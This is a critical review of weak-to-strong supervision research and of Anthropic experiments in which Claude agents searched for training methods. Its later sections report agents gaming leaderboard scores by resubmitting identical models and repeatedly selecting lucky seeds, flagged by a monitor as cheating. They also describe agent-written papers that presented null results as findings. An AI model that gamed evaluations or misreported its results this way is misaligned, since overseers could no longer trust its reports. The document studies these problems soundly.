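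Even in the older field, ten labels per class is not a universal threshold. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) measured how many correct labels direct training needs to match training on weak labels and then correct ones. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six established datasets, but more than 1,000 on two new ones, Amazon31 and Banking77. The new datasets have many more classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 32 per class for Amazon31 and 13 for Banking77.

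The closest weak-to-strong test is in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024). It divides an imaginary budget between correct labels, which cost one unit each, and weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, which cost a tenth as much. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The table gives the student's average accuracy (%) on three binary classification datasets at the best division of each budget.

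| Training method | 17 | 65 | 257 | 1,025 | 4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, then correct labels | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| The same, with two weakly labelled examples in each prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| The same, with the confidence loss | 59 | 69 | 76 | 82 | 86 |
| The same, with correct labels for the least certain examples | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| *Best share of weak labels in the first row* | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

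With a budget of 65, it was best to buy only weak labels. About 650 weak labels were more useful than 65 correct ones, even though 65 is over 30 per class, well above the number at which direct training had won on most of Zhu and colleagues' classification datasets. Buying only correct labels became the best choice only when the budget reached the thousands. Weak labels therefore compare much better with correct ones here than in the older field, although the exact crossover depends on the assumed price.

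Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during finetuning added up to 5 points, as much as many published methods gain, and required no ground truth. The confidence loss never beat the plain version. Most of the standard deviations across three seeds were 1 to 3 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Stronger students may need fewer correct labels. On MMLU questions, Mallen and Belrose found that even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached about 92% with 16 or fewer, but they call this result weak evidence because OpenAI's finetuning service differs from their own setup in several ways. If the trend is real, a few expert-checked answers will become a harder baseline to beat as students improve, on tasks that experts can still check.

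A method that uses no ground truth, even for tuning, doesn't have to beat one that does. But Lang and colleagues trained their classifier on questions with correct answers, so a fair baseline would finetune the student on the weak labels and then on those same answers. A result from Burns and colleagues suggests this could work well. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% on the original strong model and 78% on one already finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Zhu and colleagues recommend that papers also report how many correct labels direct training needs to match a new method. A few dozen might be enough to match a gain of a few points in weak-to-strong supervision.

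## What happened when AI agents searched for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods with little human guidance. The agents raised the best PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, a far larger gain than most method papers report. They did this by trying many ideas and keeping whatever scored best on the test, so the later trials of their ideas on other tasks and models matter more than the 0.97.

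### The task and the human baseline

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion weights, to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. They chose this pair because the gap between the two was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each finetuning run took less than two hours. They built three two-way classification tasks, each with a familiar and a less familiar test set.

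| Testbed | What the model judges | Training data and familiar test | Less familiar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | Which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

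Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: naive finetuning, finetuning on only the confident weak labels, an unsupervised method that starts from the strong model's zero-shot answers, and critic training, which trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The fifth baseline was a zero-shot prompt that Anthropic had already optimised for its own pretrained models. Most baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best of the four tuned methods reached 0.23 on chat preference. This set of baselines is better than those in most method papers because it includes both prompting and a simple confidence filter.

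The search used only the chat preference task, because the other two tasks were easier to solve by shortcuts. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. They had the code for the baselines and a forum for sharing results. They worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

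The comparison with the two researchers was unequal. The researchers tuned four existing methods for a week, while the agents could also invent new ones and build on each other's code. Some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 must come from the agents' larger number of attempts. The experiment did not control for this, for example by having a second team of agents spend 800 hours only tuning the existing methods.

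### What the agents came up with

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model for a pattern of activity that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak label. After a short round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. It repeats this for 16 seeds and averages the students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

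Averaging over 16 seeds is a sensible way to reduce seed noise, but it usually raises accuracy too, so a fair baseline would average 16 naive students. Three of the five ideas that Wen and colleagues describe in detail also use both orders of the replies, which the baselines could do just as easily.

A much simpler idea scored 0.68. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. The tuned baseline that used only confident labels scored at most 0.23, since that was the best result of the four baselines. Tripling the PGR just by adding the remaining data afterwards would be surprising. The order of training may matter that much, but the baseline could also have been poorly tuned, or the 0.68 could be a lucky result among many. Retraining both methods with new seeds would help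 distinguish these explanations.

### How the test set became a validation set

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. A validation set is used to choose between methods, and a test set is used to measure the chosen method on questions that played no part in the choice. Here the same questions were used for both, so whenever an agent kept an idea because its score had risen, it was using the test answers indirectly. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set.

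Limiting submissions suppressed the agents' attempts to game the score only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under more practical limits, the agents kept trying and planned their submissions more carefully.

In the extreme case mentioned earlier, an agent used the model from its best-scoring seed to train the next generation of models. Repeating this can inflate a score more than picking the best seed once. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, purely because of luck with the test questions. The best of ten seeds will score about 1.5 points too high. If the next generation inherits half of this excess through its training labels, the best of its ten seeds will score about 2.3 points too high, and after many generations the excess will approach 3.1 points. If each generation inherited all of the excess,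 the score would be 7.7 points too high after five generations, compared with 2.2 points after picking the best of 50 seeds once.

In practice, some seeds produce better models, and their students may inherit that advantage. Repeated selection can therefore bring real progress, but we cannot tell from the test score how much of the rise is real. The agents also exploited the scoring in other ways, and Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying such entries. Disqualification cannot remove the selection bias, because the agents also used test scores to choose between legitimate ideas.

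Luck probably doesn't explain most of the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The gain of 0.74 is about three quarters of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and Wen and colleagues had picked two models with a large gap. But the improvement could be real and still be limited to this dataset and these models.

### Moving the ideas to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat search to mathematics and code. They could retune the settings but not add or remove parts of the method. The better idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic notes that 0.47 is still twice the human baseline. The second idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

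The 0.94 on mathematics problems is the best evidence that the search found something useful. The agents had not developed the idea on such problems, so a lucky set of chat questions could not have produced the result. The exact figure is less certain, because retuning gives each method another chance to benefit from luck.

A completely different dataset is a stricter test than unfamiliar questions from the same task. Wen and colleagues found that ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the less familiar test questions. They recommend searching for ideas on several datasets and then testing them on entirely new datasets.

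### One trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Accounts differ on which idea it was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, repeats this. But Wen and colleagues write in their technical post that it was EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 in the search. The technical post is more specific and comes directly from the researchers, so the method that scored 0.97 probably never had a production trial.

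EM Posterior first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. Bayes' rule combines the two opinions into a new label. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor prefers B in 40% of cases where A is better and in 60% of cases where B is better, the new probability for A is

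$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the new label overrules the supervisor. The student trains on these labels, and its own predictions then help to produce better labels for another round.

On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. If the researchers tried several configurations, even this gain probably includes some luck. They attribute the result to the first step, saying the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. For example, if the strong model gives A a 50% chance, the formula gives A a new probability of 0.4, so the label still favours B. The method then makes the weak labels less confident without correcting any of them.

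Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had preferences that they failed to elicit. They had asked it to choose A or B with a single token, and had not tried letting it reason first or scoring whole replies. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result and have not tested it.

The trial shows that an idea can reach a PGR of 0.78 in the search and still produce no noticeable gain on the first attempt in production. It does not show that the agents' other ideas would fail, or that this one cannot work on large models. The model, the dataset and the training system all changed at once, so any of them could be responsible for the difference. There may also have been a real gain too small to distinguish from the noise, but the post does not report how large the noise was.

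Wen and colleagues released their code and datasets, but no one appears to have published an independent rerun. Rerunning the final methods would cost much less than repeating the search, because the models are small.

### The August 2026 follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) repeated the approach with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a better design. Teams of five agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). None of the experiments had a weak supervisor, and most methods trained the model partly on its own outputs, so the study is good evidence about automated search but only indirect evidence about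 weak labels.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. This resembles PGR, but the denominator is more stable, because a perfect score has no training noise and they used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, so the gap could not be tiny. Each search used three to five benchmarks and combined their scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement.

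The new design also reduced the problem of selection. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before training a model with it, so they could not change their reasons after seeing the result. Another benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden throughout the search.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For deception, the best method closed 82% in the main run, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, so that result did not depend on one lucky search. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if the methods had no effect there. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger,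 which is a harder test than retraining the same model with a new seed.

### Whether the top of the leaderboard means anything

In the version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues report testing methods from different positions on the leaderboard for two behaviours. They tested each method in 100 conversations using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. Lower scores are better.

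| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom of the leaderboard and the middle. On deception, the winner scored slightly worse than the middle method, and their 95% intervals overlap heavily. Large leaderboard differences therefore predicted behaviour in new conversations, but differences within the top half predicted little or nothing. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to tell whether progress stops above the middle or only slows. Still, this result is the most direct evidence from either study about small gains that come from heavy selection.

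They also tested what happens when agents search on only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was developed on, but 2% on one other benchmark and −12% on another. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), three teams each used a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods hardly changed the scores on the others. The April search also used a single task, though its test set combined several datasets. Its best idea carried over much better than these methods did.

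Some agents again tried to benefit from luck by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

A monitor cannot catch every repeated attempt, because testing a slightly modified method also gives an agent another chance at a lucky score. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. The best score among many such variants would be too high even if every agent followed the rules. The benchmarks had only about 200 questions on average, so chance could noticeably affect the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards.

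### Comparing searches needs repeated runs too

In April, nine agents with different starting directions reached 0.97, while nine without them reached a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. Wen and colleagues concluded that different directions make the search much more efficient. But they ran only one team of each kind, and agents on a team share their results, so the comparison is between two runs.

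The follow-up had a better test of a similar question. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams in which each agent started from a different human idea, seven in which all the agents shared one idea, and seven without any. The different ideas made the search more varied for about the first 20 methods, but the final scores were similar. They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and found no clear difference. The follow-up used different tasks and more specific starting ideas, so the April conclusion may still be right, but it rests on one team of each kind, which is weak evidence.

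A sycophancy comparison in the follow-up has the same weakness. Agents that could see each other's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents that could not, but each figure comes from one search. When Chen and colleagues repeated a search under the same conditions, the result changed by more than this difference. They describe the advantage of seeing other agents' results only as suggestive.

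### What the better design leaves open

A low-powered test can also hide harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's general abilities, but with 200 to 300 questions per ability, a method failed only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No drop was individually significant, but drops for all ten methods are very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for every method answering the same 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote in the PDF version's abstract that the agents preserved general capability, but the other two versions have the more accurate "largely preserving".

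The comparison with people was unequal again. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results. The agents had up to 48 hours and could learn from every score. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over the best methods of several searches, while the human ideas closed 20%, averaged over six single attempts. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues rightly say that this was not a direct comparison.

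For a study of training methods, the more important omission is a baseline trained with a carefully tuned standard method. The main results compare each method with an untrained model. This comparison shows that the training works, but not that the agents' refinements improve on a simple version of the same technique. The leaderboard results suggest that many of the refinements made little difference.

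The follow-up also had more success with a production model than the April trial did. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours their best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%. The agents searched directly on the target model, so the method did not have to transfer from a small one. But the 65% is based on the same Petri score that the agents optimised, so selection raised it somewhat.

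Both experiments gave the agents a score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. Among other faults, the agents had run experiments too small to detect an effect and then presented the absence of an effect as a finding.
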